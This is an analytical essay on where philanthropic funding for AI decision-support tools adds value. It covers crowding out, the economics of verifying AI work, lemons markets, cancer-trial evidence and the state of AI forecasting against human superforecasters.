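A good reply to the vaccine case is that funders seldom know how much work a solution needs. In Cotton-Barratt's model, each doubling of total spending has the same chance of producing the solution. If the chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold is 50%, each doubling has about a 7.5% chance. Early dollars are then more likely to be decisive than later ones, although the benefit still comes all at once. The reply fails when a funder knows that a project needs some minimum amount of money. If a tool for conceptual research needs a $2 million panel of expert raters before anyone can train it, $200,000 may achieve nothing.

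80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problem areas. sbehmer is less sure, because the usual economic argument for diminishing returns relies on competition. A firm with increasing returns can expand, cut its prices and take customers from its rivals until the gains run out, whereas a research institute would need donors to notice its increasing returns and fund its growth.

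Even the evidence can be hard to interpret. When a commenter cited studies of falling research productivity, sbehmer answered that the result depends on the unit used to measure output. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but chips have about a million times as many transistors, so each doubling adds far more of them. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder later proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which measures how existing work changes the value of additional work and allows for returns that stay constant or increase.

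### Measuring impact in months

When a funder is comparing particular tools, it can skip the question of how crowded the field is and estimate the acceleration directly. Acceleration is the number of months by which a grant brings forward a tool of a given quality. The expected impact of a grant is then

probability of success × months gained × benefit per month

Suppose two projects cost the same to fund, and having either tool a month earlier is worth b. A forecasting tool has an 80% chance of arriving 2 months earlier because of the grant, which is worth 0.8 × 2 × b = 1.6b. A conceptual research tool has only a 15% chance of success, but would arrive 18 months earlier, which is worth 0.15 × 18 × b = 2.7b. The conceptual tool is the better choice whenever its chance of success is above 1.6 / 18, or about 8.9%.

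These numbers are illustrative, and the ranking is sensitive to them:

| Case | Forecasting tool | Conceptual tool | Chance of success the conceptual tool needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 1.6b | 2.7b | 8.9% |
| A month of the forecasting tool is worth 2b | 3.2b | 2.7b | 17.8% |
| Crowding out halves the forecasting tool's gain to 1 month | 0.8b | 2.7b | 4.4% |
| Better models limit the conceptual tool's gain to 10 months | 1.6b | 1.5b | 16% |

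The value of b probably differs between the two tools. A government may use a forecasting tool every day while a conceptual tool helps a few researchers, or the conceptual tool may correct an error that many later decisions depend on. If the other numbers stay the same, the forecasting tool scores higher when a month of it is worth more than about 1.7 times a month of the conceptual tool. The formula also gives a failed project a value of zero, although a misleading tool could do harm.

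Crowding out happens when a grant displaces private money or effort that would have done the same work. If an investor was ready to give the forecasting company the whole sum on the same day, the grant does not make the tool arrive any earlier, and in effect it funds whatever the investor does with the money instead. If half the gain would have come anyway, the forecasting tool is worth 0.8b. Grants for conceptual work can also crowd out other effort. If the grant hires philosophers who would otherwise have produced half of the gain in their university jobs, the conceptual tool's 18 months become 9 and its value falls to 1.35b, less than the forecasting tool is worth without crowding out.

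Cotton-Barratt's model leaves this out because it assumes that other people's spending doesn't respond to the grant until someone solves the problem. He thought this assumption was approximately correct, but he expected that a grant might attract more money in the medium term and displace some in the long term. He hoped to find data on these effects. He did allow for the money that a solution frees for other uses. For a malaria vaccine, he suggested valuing each freed dollar at perhaps 80 cents, because he expected its owners to spend it on useful projects, though not the best ones. Money that a grant displaces from an AI forecasting company might go to another AI company, and a funder could reasonably value that money at much less.

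### Swamped by markets and better models

Estimates of the months gained can be too high for other reasons. Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe several ways an investment in an AI application can end up making no difference in Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If a grant displaces commercial work, the application may return to its earlier course unless the funder keeps paying. Later AI systems may make the same work trivially easy to repeat. The grantee's methods may also become obsolete, as older translation software did when deep learning arrived.

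Obsolescence is a particular problem for the conceptual tool, because the case for funding it depends on a long lead. An 18-month gain is possible only if nobody else would have an equally good tool for 18 months after the grantee finishes. If a new general-purpose model could do the same work after 10 months, the gain is at most 10 months, and the value falls to 1.5b. At a 15% chance of success, the tool needs a lead of about 10.7 months to match the forecasting tool's value.

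Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't think these problems rule out useful work. Markets may take a year or two to adjust, and some applications have weak commercial incentives. They suggest work that AI will be slow to automate, such as work that depends on human input. They also suggest more general assets such as good datasets, which should stay useful longer than software written around a particular model. Collecting expert judgements about good reasoning would fit both descriptions. A funder can also build an early version of a product to show companies that it is worth selling.

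A short lead can still be valuable if it comes at the right time. Because b is constant, the formula gives every month equal weight, which is reasonable if the decisions a tool could improve come at a steady rate. But if one decision matters far more than the rest, the tool has to arrive before it. A grant that speeds up a forecasting tool by two months could make it available just before an arms-control negotiation instead of just after. A speedup of eighteen months would add much less if the tool still arrived too late for the negotiation. Forethought notes that rapid AI progress makes small differences in timing more important, because a few months can separate very different levels of capability. To use this argument, a funder has to know roughly when the important decision will come, and the argument is too easy to make if every month counts as crucial.

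A lead may also last if early work speeds up later work. For example, a tool may produce training data for the better model that soon replaces it. In that case, the grant's benefit extends beyond the few weeks or months when its tool was ahead.

80,000 Hours sees some merit in the objection that AI companies will produce decision-making tools anyway, since they are racing to build models that reason well. It replies that people can look for gaps in the market and can also make the tools arrive sooner. Like Finnveden, it worries that without extra effort the tools may come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

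It adds that there is often a lag between when a product can be built and when people use it. Its example is mRNA technology, which researchers had proven by the mid-2000s, although the COVID-19 vaccines that use it arrived only in late 2020. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody could have made a COVID-19 vaccine before the virus existed, and software needs no clinical trials. But a ministry may still take months to buy a new tool, train its staff and decide how far to trust it, and a better model doesn't remove those delays by itself.

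The reply about speed applies even to projects that a competitor overtakes. Such a project may have brought later milestones forward by attracting investment or teaching others something. This is plausible for a tool that nobody else had thought of building. In a field that investors are already entering, much of that investment and knowledge might have come anyway, and the funder has to subtract that part from the project's estimated impact as well.

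## Whether companies build what is easy to verify

To estimate how many months a grant gains, a funder has to guess what investors will fund. The second premise of the argument against following the clearest progress is that commercial builders are attracted to what is easy to train and demonstrate. This is plausible, and research on cancer drugs provides some evidence for a similar pattern. But a company also needs customers, and some work that is very easy to check has hardly any.

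### How easy checking could attract money

Automatic checks make training cheaper. Human grading for even the small arithmetic experiment described earlier would cost about $530,000 at $50 an hour. Automatic checks cost very little, so a company can afford to try ideas that will probably fail.

Buyers are also more willing to pay for quality they can see, and they can see it more easily in software than in strategic advice.

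Investors have a similar problem. If two startups sell software that repairs bugs, an investor can give both the same hundred bugs and count how many each one fixes. If they sell strategic advice, the investor has to rely on the founders' reputations and on reports from customers, who may not know whether the advice was good either.

But a public score also gives competitors a target, and customers can switch as soon as someone beats it. Easy checking may therefore bring in many companies and leave each with little profit.

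### A model of automating and verifying

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around the difference between doing work and checking it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) They line up all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and give task i two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

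cost to verify = w × t / S

K stands for computing power and accumulated knowledge, w for the wage, t for the time until the true outcome is known, and S for the checker's experience. A company uses AI for a task if automating it costs less than the wage. It can afford to check the result if verifying it costs less than a budget, B.

The full delay t counts even if the checking takes only an hour, because Catalini and colleagues treat the expert as answerable for the result until the outcome is known. Suppose w is 1, S is 10, B is 5 and t is in days. The company can then afford to check anything that resolves within B × S / w = 50 days. A failed software test shows up in seconds, well within that limit. A forecast that resolves in 180 days costs 18 to verify, more than three times the budget, and a three-year strategy costs about 110. An expert with twice the experience would raise the limit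 to 100 days at the same wage. But such experts charge more, and their wages may rise faster than their efficiency.

The two thresholds divide work into four regimes:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. If these are 60% and 40%, the gap is 20 points. The share of tasks that AI does unchecked can be larger than the gap. If AI can cheaply do only half of the verifiable tasks, it does 60% of all tasks and people can check a third of that work, so unchecked AI work makes up 40% of all tasks. Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen, because computing power keeps growing while checking depends on human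 time and experience.

They call the resulting economic shift "measurability-biased technical change". Economists have often described earlier technology as skill-biased, meaning it replaced routine work and protected educated workers. In this model, education doesn't protect workers if someone can score their work. Wu (2026) summarizes the idea in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, slides for a California state senator's town hall: "If it can be measured, it can be industrialized." The price of measurable work falls towards the cost of computing, and the profits go to people who can check AI's work and take responsibility for it.

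This only partly supports the second premise. Catalini and colleagues say that the first widely used AI products were ones people could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. But they expect companies to sell work that nobody can afford to verify, because competition pushes them to deploy it anyway. They describe corporate strategy and economic policy as "dangerously easy to fake", because an AI system can produce persuasive arguments and good quarterly figures long before any failure appears. In the model, companies build plenty of products for hard-to-verify work, but there is no assurance that the products are any good. The paper advises investors to move towards what is not yet measurable, which is the opposite of what the premise predicts.

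All of this is theoretical, because Catalini and colleagues assume the cost curves and derive the consequences, taking wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing as given. They only sketch extensions of the model to wages and the market for verification. They cite data showing a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but those data bear on the training of future experts, not on what investors prefer to fund.

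The pattern of early adoption is the closest they come to evidence for the premise, and I would not put much weight on it.

People can see in seconds whether a chatbot's answer is clear, but not whether its medical advice is correct. *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray's account of the model for MIT's business school, also lists summaries as quick to check, but nobody can tell what a summary left out without reading the original. Chatbots and summaries may have sold well because people liked them immediately.

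The formula for verification also omits much of what makes epistemic work hard to check. In the formula, tasks differ only in their delay, so a six-month forecast counts as hard to verify, although an evaluator can score hundreds of them together with little effort. The formula can represent conceptual clarification only as a task with an infinite delay, and it can't represent a judge with a consistent bias.

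### Markets where buyers cannot judge quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained what can happen when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Its example was used cars, where a "lemon" is a car with hidden faults. When Akerlof shared the 2001 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the single most important contribution to its field.

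The same reasoning applies to AI research assistants. Suppose half of the assistants on sale are reliable. A reliable one is worth $1,000 a year to a customer and costs $700 to provide, while an unreliable one is worth $200 and costs $100. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $600. Sellers of reliable assistants lose money at that price and leave the market. Customers then expect an unreliable assistant and pay no more than $200, although many would have paid $800 for a reliable one.

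If three quarters of the assistants were reliable, the average assistant would be worth $800, and sellers of reliable ones could stay in the market. With these numbers, those sellers can stay as long as at least 62.5% of all assistants are reliable.

Economists use the term "credence goods" for products that buyers can't judge even after using them, unlike a car, whose faults show when it breaks down. Much expert advice is a credence good. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) points out that customers in such markets can't discipline experts by choosing better ones. Legal liability is often little help, because fraud or negligence may be impossible to prove. AI models might help by giving buyers expert knowledge of their own, but the paper treats this as an open question.

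*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes an experiment that recreates the lemons problem with AI systems. Participants repeatedly choose between good and bad systems, and some get more information about quality than others. Those who get none have to learn from how the systems perform over many rounds. A customer for forecasts can learn this way, though slowly, but someone who uses an assistant to clarify concepts can't, because they never get a result to learn from.

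Akerlof's argument and the model of Catalini and colleagues both predict a shortage of quality more than of products. A funder who sees twenty startups selling AI strategy advice therefore can't conclude that good advice will follow.

### Cancer drugs and the length of the wait

Better evidence that slow results discourage companies comes from medicine. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) matched a US registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients survived. It compared 201 groups of patients, most defined by a type of cancer and how far it had spread.

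The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually approves a cancer drug only if it helps patients live longer. Trials take longer when patients would live longer without the drug. For example, a private firm funded a 3-year trial for prostate cancer that had spread, while the government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial for early-stage prostate cancer.

Across all the groups, a 10-percentage-point higher five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10% of whom survived five years. Just over 6,000 enrolled patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survived that long. Only around 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

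This pattern could have other explanations, such as early cancers being scientifically harder to treat or patients with advanced cancer wanting new drugs more. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA has long accepted surrogate endpoints, early measurements such as blood cell counts that are used in place of survival and make trials shorter. In their sample, 92% of approved drugs for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53% for other cancers.

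Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. The difference falls to about 78% after adjusting for the number of patients, and to about 59% after adjusting for the years of life lost. Among cancers with poor survival, where trials are short anyway, blood cancers did not have significantly more trials. This makes it less likely that they attracted more research simply because they were easier to study.

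Governments would also prefer quick results, all else being equal, so Budish and colleagues compared publicly and privately funded trials. When the survival rate was 10 points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, and privately funded trials fell by a further 4.4%. Private firms were more sensitive to the wait, but most of the decline appeared in public research too. The registry did not list a sponsor for about half the trials. Budish and colleagues estimated that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost around 890,000 years of life because of long waits.

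*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* disputes the finding because companies mostly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, several of which have high survival rates even at stage III. This objection is weak because these cancers are common, so their drugs have many potential buyers, and companies may still concentrate on the most ill patients within each cancer. Budish and colleagues addressed both points by adjusting for the number of patients and comparing stages of the same cancer.

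### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison with drug firms works best for projects whose results arrive late. A company choosing between a tool for forecasting next month's sales and one for ten-year policy forecasts faces a similar choice, and an accepted early measure of quality might attract investment to the slower project.

Unlike a drug firm, which can't sell its product until a regulator accepts the evidence, an AI company can sell strategic advice without providing any. Slow verification may therefore discourage AI companies from improving their advice but not from selling it.

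Patents also matter more in medicine. US patents last 20 years, and drug firms usually file them before trials begin, so a long trial uses up much of the protected period. Budish and colleagues could not separate this effect from firms' impatience. An AI company may fear fast-moving rivals more than an expiring patent, but the result is similar if those rivals copy its product before it recovers its costs.

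Surrogates also have to predict the outcome they stand in for. According to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers between 1973 and 2003, while improvements in other cancers were concentrated among the deadliest. This suggests that the extra research helped patients. But early measures can mislead. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* warns that the time before a tumour grows again is often a poor guide to survival. In one trial cited in the American Association for Cancer Research's *Improving Methods to Collect and Analyze Overall Survival Data*, adding the drug venetoclax to an existing treatment improved the early measures but worsened survival.

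Cancer trials still often rely on surrogates. According to *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers*, only 12% of recent blood cancer trials used overall survival as their main measure, compared with 35% for solid tumours. Williams told The ASCO Post, a cancer newspaper, that she and her colleagues supported only surrogates that mainstream medicine had accepted. Nobody could test an early measure of conceptual clarity the way doctors can eventually test a surrogate against survival.

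### Checkable work without customers

Ease of checking and commercial demand can come apart in both directions:

| | Many paying buyers | Few paying buyers |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Coding assistants; forecasts for financial trading | Forecasts for public policy; finding errors in published papers |
| **Hard to check** | "Deep research" reports; writing help; general advice from chatbots | Conceptual clarification; tools for ethical reasoning |

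Much of the money on the right-hand side of the table comes from the small philanthropic programmes described earlier. The table sorts examples and omits dollar amounts, so it can't show how common each combination is.

Finding errors in papers can be as easy to check as software. If a psychology paper reports a t-statistic of 1.80 with 28 degrees of freedom and a two-sided p-value of 0.04, a program can recalculate the p-value in a fraction of a second and get about 0.08, above the usual threshold for significance. But it is unclear who would pay for this. The paper's authors may not want to know, the journal has already published it, and many readers would benefit, but each only a little.

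Budish and colleagues note that no profit-seeking firm would run an expensive trial of whether a pattern of exercise prevents heart disease, because anyone could use the answer without paying. A public forecast of next winter's flu cases has the same drawback. A trading firm, by contrast, can keep a forecast of oil prices to itself and profit from it. The two forecasts may be equally easy to score, and the same model could produce both.

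Buyers will pay for work that is hard to check when it gives them another benefit they can see. A manager who would have needed two days to write a market report knows immediately that an AI draft saved time. The report may also impress a board or justify a decision the manager has already made. It can provide all these benefits even if its conclusions are wrong. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden observes that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true.

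The second premise should therefore be that companies tend to build what customers can judge and will pay for, which may be speed or polish. For a funder, the most promising work is checkable but has few buyers, because its results can be measured and a grant is less likely to displace private money. It is unclear how much of this work will come as a by-product of commercial forecasting systems.

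### Understanding the world and building technology

Finnveden's contrast between understanding and building helps explain why companies might neglect much of epistemic AI. He uses "understanding" to mean work such as forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy. Comparing someone improving a battery with someone trying to explain a fall in a country's birth rate illustrates the four differences he names.

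- **Feedback:** The engineer can test a new battery in the laboratory. Nobody can rerun the country's last thirty years with cheaper housing.
- **Mathematical models:** Equations describe much of what happens inside a battery. They are less accurate and less useful for decisions about having children.
- **Separate parts:** The engineer can work on one component at a time. An explanation of the birth rate has to combine messy evidence about wages, religion, childcare and much else.
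- **Politics:** Few people have strong political feelings about electrodes. Many would like a particular explanation of the birth rate to be true.

Only the difference in feedback is directly about verification. The other differences can deter companies even when the work is easy to verify. A startup may struggle to sell part of an explanation the way it can sell one component of a battery, and a customer may refuse to pay for an accurate report that reaches an unwelcome conclusion. Market research is a plausible exception, since companies pay well to understand their customers.

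He also guesses that forecasting has not caught on more widely among people, despite its clear scores, because good forecasting habits don't help outsiders enough to beat experienced professionals who lack them. Professions also change their habits slowly. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, because people already measure AI numerically and AI's other advantages will give them strong reasons to adopt it. If he is right about human forecasters, a measurable product can go without customers for years because it fits badly into how people work.

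### Who pays, who benefits and how long it takes

Budish and colleagues' model is a better way to predict neglect than verifiability alone. A firm invests if its yearly profit, multiplied by the number of years it expects to earn that profit, at least covers the cost. Society gains if the yearly benefit, multiplied by the number of years the product is used, covers the same cost. An investment can be worthwhile for society but not for the firm, because the firm collects only part of the benefit or profits for only part of the time the product is useful. They cite past estimates that drug companies capture between 2% and 20% of the benefits.

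Suppose four AI tools each cost $4 million to develop and would bring society $10 million of benefit a year. In every case, rivals will copy the tool three years after the company starts, which ends its profits but not the benefit to users. Leaving out discounting and the risk of failure, the company's decision looks like this:

| Tool | Profit per year | Wait before sales | Total profit | Built without a grant? |
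|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for traders | $2 million | 6 months | $5 million | Yes |
| Forecasts for public health | $0.2 million | 6 months | $0.5 million | No |
| Polished research reports | $2 million | None | $6 million | Yes |
| Strategic advice sold on proven results | $2 million | 2 years | $2 million | No |

The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a funder should ask who would pay, who else would benefit and how long the seller would have to wait. The company builds only one of the two forecasting tools, although both are equally easy to check. The reports and the strategic advice are both hard to check, and it builds the one whose customers don't ask for proof.

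A shorter wait could change the last row. If customers accepted an expert panel's verdict after six months, the company would have two and a half years of sales and earn $5 million, enough to build the strategy tool without a grant. The quality of the advice would then depend on how well the panel's early verdicts predicted the results.

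## Forecasting and code-scored research: how much would be built anyway

Forecasting and code-scored research both have clear feedback and paying customers, so if measurable progress would happen without charity, it should happen in these two fields. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, mostly thanks to AI companies, startups and hobbyists. AI companies also use code-scored research to speed up their own work. A funder therefore has to look for what these groups leave out.

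### Training on questions with known answers

To train a forecasting model, developers collect questions that have already resolved, such as whether a central bank cut interest rates by a certain date. They show the model only news from before the outcome and have it reason to a probability several times. They then score each probability against the outcome, so nobody has to grade the reasoning.

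Suppose a model makes four attempts at forecasting an event, giving it chances of 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. The Brier scores (squared errors, so lower is better) are 0.36, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, with an average of 0.155. Training makes the two attempts that beat this average more likely, especially the 90% one. Training on this question alone would make the model overconfident. Over many questions the effect reverses, because each 90% forecast of an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81.

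*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus and about 80 outside sources, describes several experiments of this kind. The startup Mantic used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and tested it on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's average rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On yes-or-no questions, that is equivalent to raising the probability given to the right answer from about 65% to 69%.

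Another company, Lightning Rod, trained a smaller model called Foresight-32B, which had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions kept out of its training. Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large but didn't have this training, scored 0.211. Small models trained this way still fell short of the best commercial models of their time, so the main gain may be cheaper forecasts.

### How the future leaks into a backtest

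Mantic's scores and Foresight-32B's Brier score came from backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened. Backtests give developers hundreds of scores in an afternoon, but information about the outcome can reach the model through its training data, or through a search that returns an article with the wrong date or an old web page that someone has since updated.

A few leaks can decide a comparison. Suppose a model would honestly score 0.20, but on 10 questions out of 100 it has seen the answer and scores 0.01. Its average falls to 0.181. In October 2025, the whole gap between superforecasters and the best AI model was 0.02, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

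Telling a model to ignore information about the outcome doesn't solve the problem. One experiment in the Metaculus synthesis found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore the outcome and models that had no information about it. The synthesis also gives reasons to doubt a result from Phan and colleagues, whose system seemed to beat the human crowd on 177 past questions, scoring 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). Without a final statistical adjustment, which the crowd's forecasts never received, the system scored 0.0999. An informal check on different questions failed to reproduce the result.

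FutureSearch points out that even when no answers leak, a model trained closer to the date of a question knows the recent news better and so searches more effectively. The models on its leaderboard have training data ending between June 2025 and May 2026, which makes small differences in their scores hard to interpret.

### AI against expert forecasters

Live tournaments avoid leakage, because nobody knows the answers yet. Metaculus has compared a team of its best professional forecasters with a team of AI bots in six seasons since 2024. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how the 2026 spring season worked. Ten professionals had three days to forecast each of 99 questions, and the bots then answered within 90 minutes without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the team by their results on other questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's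 score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

so 0 is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each season's average into the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the professionals had put at 70%.

| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|
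| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). That doesn't prove an exact tie. In spring, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, or 66.7% to 71.7% in the table's terms. The best individuals still had an edge in summer, when four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

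Results on ForecastBench are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute had projected parity in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

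Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores on ForecastBench come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells forecasts by people, but the institute that runs ForecastBench also acknowledges the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The objection doesn't apply to Metaculus, where people and bots answered the same questions at the same time.

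About half the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and entrants receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic, calculated in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August none of 527 forecasters had clearly beaten that price after correcting for the number of tests, and 442 had done worse than someone who simply copied it. The superforecasters hadn't clearly beaten it either, so the result barely changes the comparison between people and AI. But it does suggest that some of the skill forecasters show on these questions comes from the market price.

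Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a public contest with about fifty questions a season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August. De Neufville works with the forecasting company Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

Coefficient Giving's guess that general-purpose models might match superforecasters before 2030 now looks too cautious. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems and would catch up with top human forecasters by the end of the year.

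### The money in forecasting

Founders of forecasting companies report large trading profits. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander relays Preseen's claim that it turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and FutureSearch's claim that it was beating the stock market by 25%. Founders whose bots lost money are less likely to mention it at a conference, so these claims are weak evidence of the typical result. Such stories do attract investors, though.

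Prediction markets offer limited opportunities. Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat his success, because his AI had already taken the easy profits on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems had started competing for the rest. Stock and commodity markets are much larger. Bridgewater, a big hedge fund, has been trying to hire human superforecasters, so it has an obvious use for software that forecasts as well as they do.

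Companies can also sell forecasts directly. FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 in credits to estimate the chance that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would charge tens of thousands of dollars for weeks of work.

A funder can roughly estimate how many months a better forecasting tool would gain. Much of the specialised work goes into scaffolding, the software that has a general model run searches, make several separate forecasts and average them. In autumn 2025, the five best systems with scaffolding beat the same models without it by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus's scale. The underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so good scaffolding improved forecasts by about as much as waiting 6 to 12 months for better models.

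A grant would add less than that, because other people are building scaffolding too. Hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in the spring season. In a survey of bot makers the previous autumn, development time had almost no correlation with score (r = 0.08), and some of the top ten bots had taken under 40 hours to build. A project that aims only to build a more accurate general forecaster is therefore a weak candidate for charitable funding, even though its results would be easy to measure.

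### Forecasts that markets leave out

The tests that show parity cover a narrow range of questions. Every question in Metaculus's spring season concerned events between January and May 2026, and ForecastBench adds a system to its main leaderboard 50 days after it enters. Nobody knows whether a system that forecasts well a few months ahead also forecasts well a decade ahead.

Traders have little reason to research long-range questions. Someone who pays 80 cents for a contract that will certainly pay $1 makes 25%, which is an excellent return over a month but only about 4.6% a year over five years. Businesses do care about some long-range questions, such as demand for electricity, but a forecast seller who needs a track record would have to wait years for the first score.

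Long-range forecasts are therefore hard to trust, even though they are easy to get. Preseen gave 8.8% on the question about colds, FutureSearch gave 7%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, since all three may have relied on the same evidence and habits of thought. The two AI systems gave a US–China treaty to slow down AI a 1% and a 2.2% chance. Alexander, whose movement is working towards such a treaty, decided that the question was outside the range where they are reliable. He may be right, but anyone can say this about a forecast they dislike, and there are no scores to test the claim.

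Forecasts about AI have done badly so far. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. One miss proves little, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Funders and governments need these forecasts to plan for AI.

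#### Conditional forecasts

Policymakers mostly want to know what will happen if they do something. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell these conditional forecasts, so a funder doesn't need to pay for the feature, but evidence that it works is missing. About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is preparing a new test.

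These questions resolve only when the condition comes true. If that happens for one question in five, an evaluator who needs 784 scored questions, as in the earlier example, has to ask 3,920. Prediction markets have a similar problem, because they must refund every bet whose condition fails.

An accurate conditional forecast can also give bad advice. Suppose half of all winters bring severe flu. A vaccination campaign reduces the chance that hospitals overflow from 80% to 60% in a severe winter, and from 10% to 5% in a mild one. But the government runs the campaign in 80% of severe winters and only 10% of mild ones. Then

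P(overflow | campaign) = (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.05) / 0.45 ≈ 54%

P(overflow | no campaign) = (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.10) / 0.55 ≈ 23%

Both forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes a helpful campaign look harmful. A minister deciding before anyone knows how severe the winter will be needs two different numbers, 32.5% with the campaign and 45% without it.

Forecasters can get closer to the second pair by asking separately about severe and mild winters. Ten such background factors, each present or absent, produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. According to Alexander, at least one company tries something like this, and no studies show how well it works.

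The institute tests causal forecasts using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they observe both what happened and what would have happened otherwise. The experiment might show how much accuracy AI systems lose when they move from ordinary questions to causal ones, although a civilisation in a game is much simpler than a real one. It is hard to see who would pay for this work commercially.

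#### Questions with no market

If AI systems relied heavily on market prices, they would be less useful for questions that nobody bets on. But by July, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters on the ForecastBench questions generated from public data series, which have no market price. These questions suit AI, though, because it helps to look up figures and calculate how often something has happened before. One-off events that no market covers are harder to forecast and have been tested less.

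The larger gap is that nobody asks the forecasting questions that would help public agencies make decisions. At $8 each, 500 forecasts a month for public health agencies would cost $48,000 a year, less than the smallest typical grant in Coefficient Giving's call for proposals. A grantee would spend most of its effort finding out which decisions the agencies face, writing precise questions about them and persuading officials to look at the forecasts, none of which a more accurate model would do by itself.

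Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a small working example of using commercial AI forecasting systems for questions that matter to the public. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, with the AI systems' reasoning, beside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. Readers can later compare all of them with what happened.

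### Models with a strict cutoff

In the April essay for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden suggest that the most useful near-term investment in AI forecasting might be data infrastructure, such as a set of language models trained with strict historical cutoffs. A model that has read nothing written after 2015 could answer questions about 2016 to 2020, and researchers could score all its answers the same day.

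This would help most with long horizons. An evaluator testing today's models on five-year forecasts has to wait until 2031. For a model with a cutoff at the end of 2015, thousands of five-year questions have already resolved. Researchers could compare forecasting methods, such as starting from historical frequencies or building a detailed model of causes, and see whether the best method for next month is also the best for five years ahead.

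The commercial case for a model with no information about events after a set date is weak. Customers don't want an assistant that can't answer questions about COVID-19. A forecasting company might train such a model for its own tests, but it would have little reason to share it. A grant could pay for a public version that every researcher can use, and it would be easy to check whether the grantee's model contained any trace of later events.

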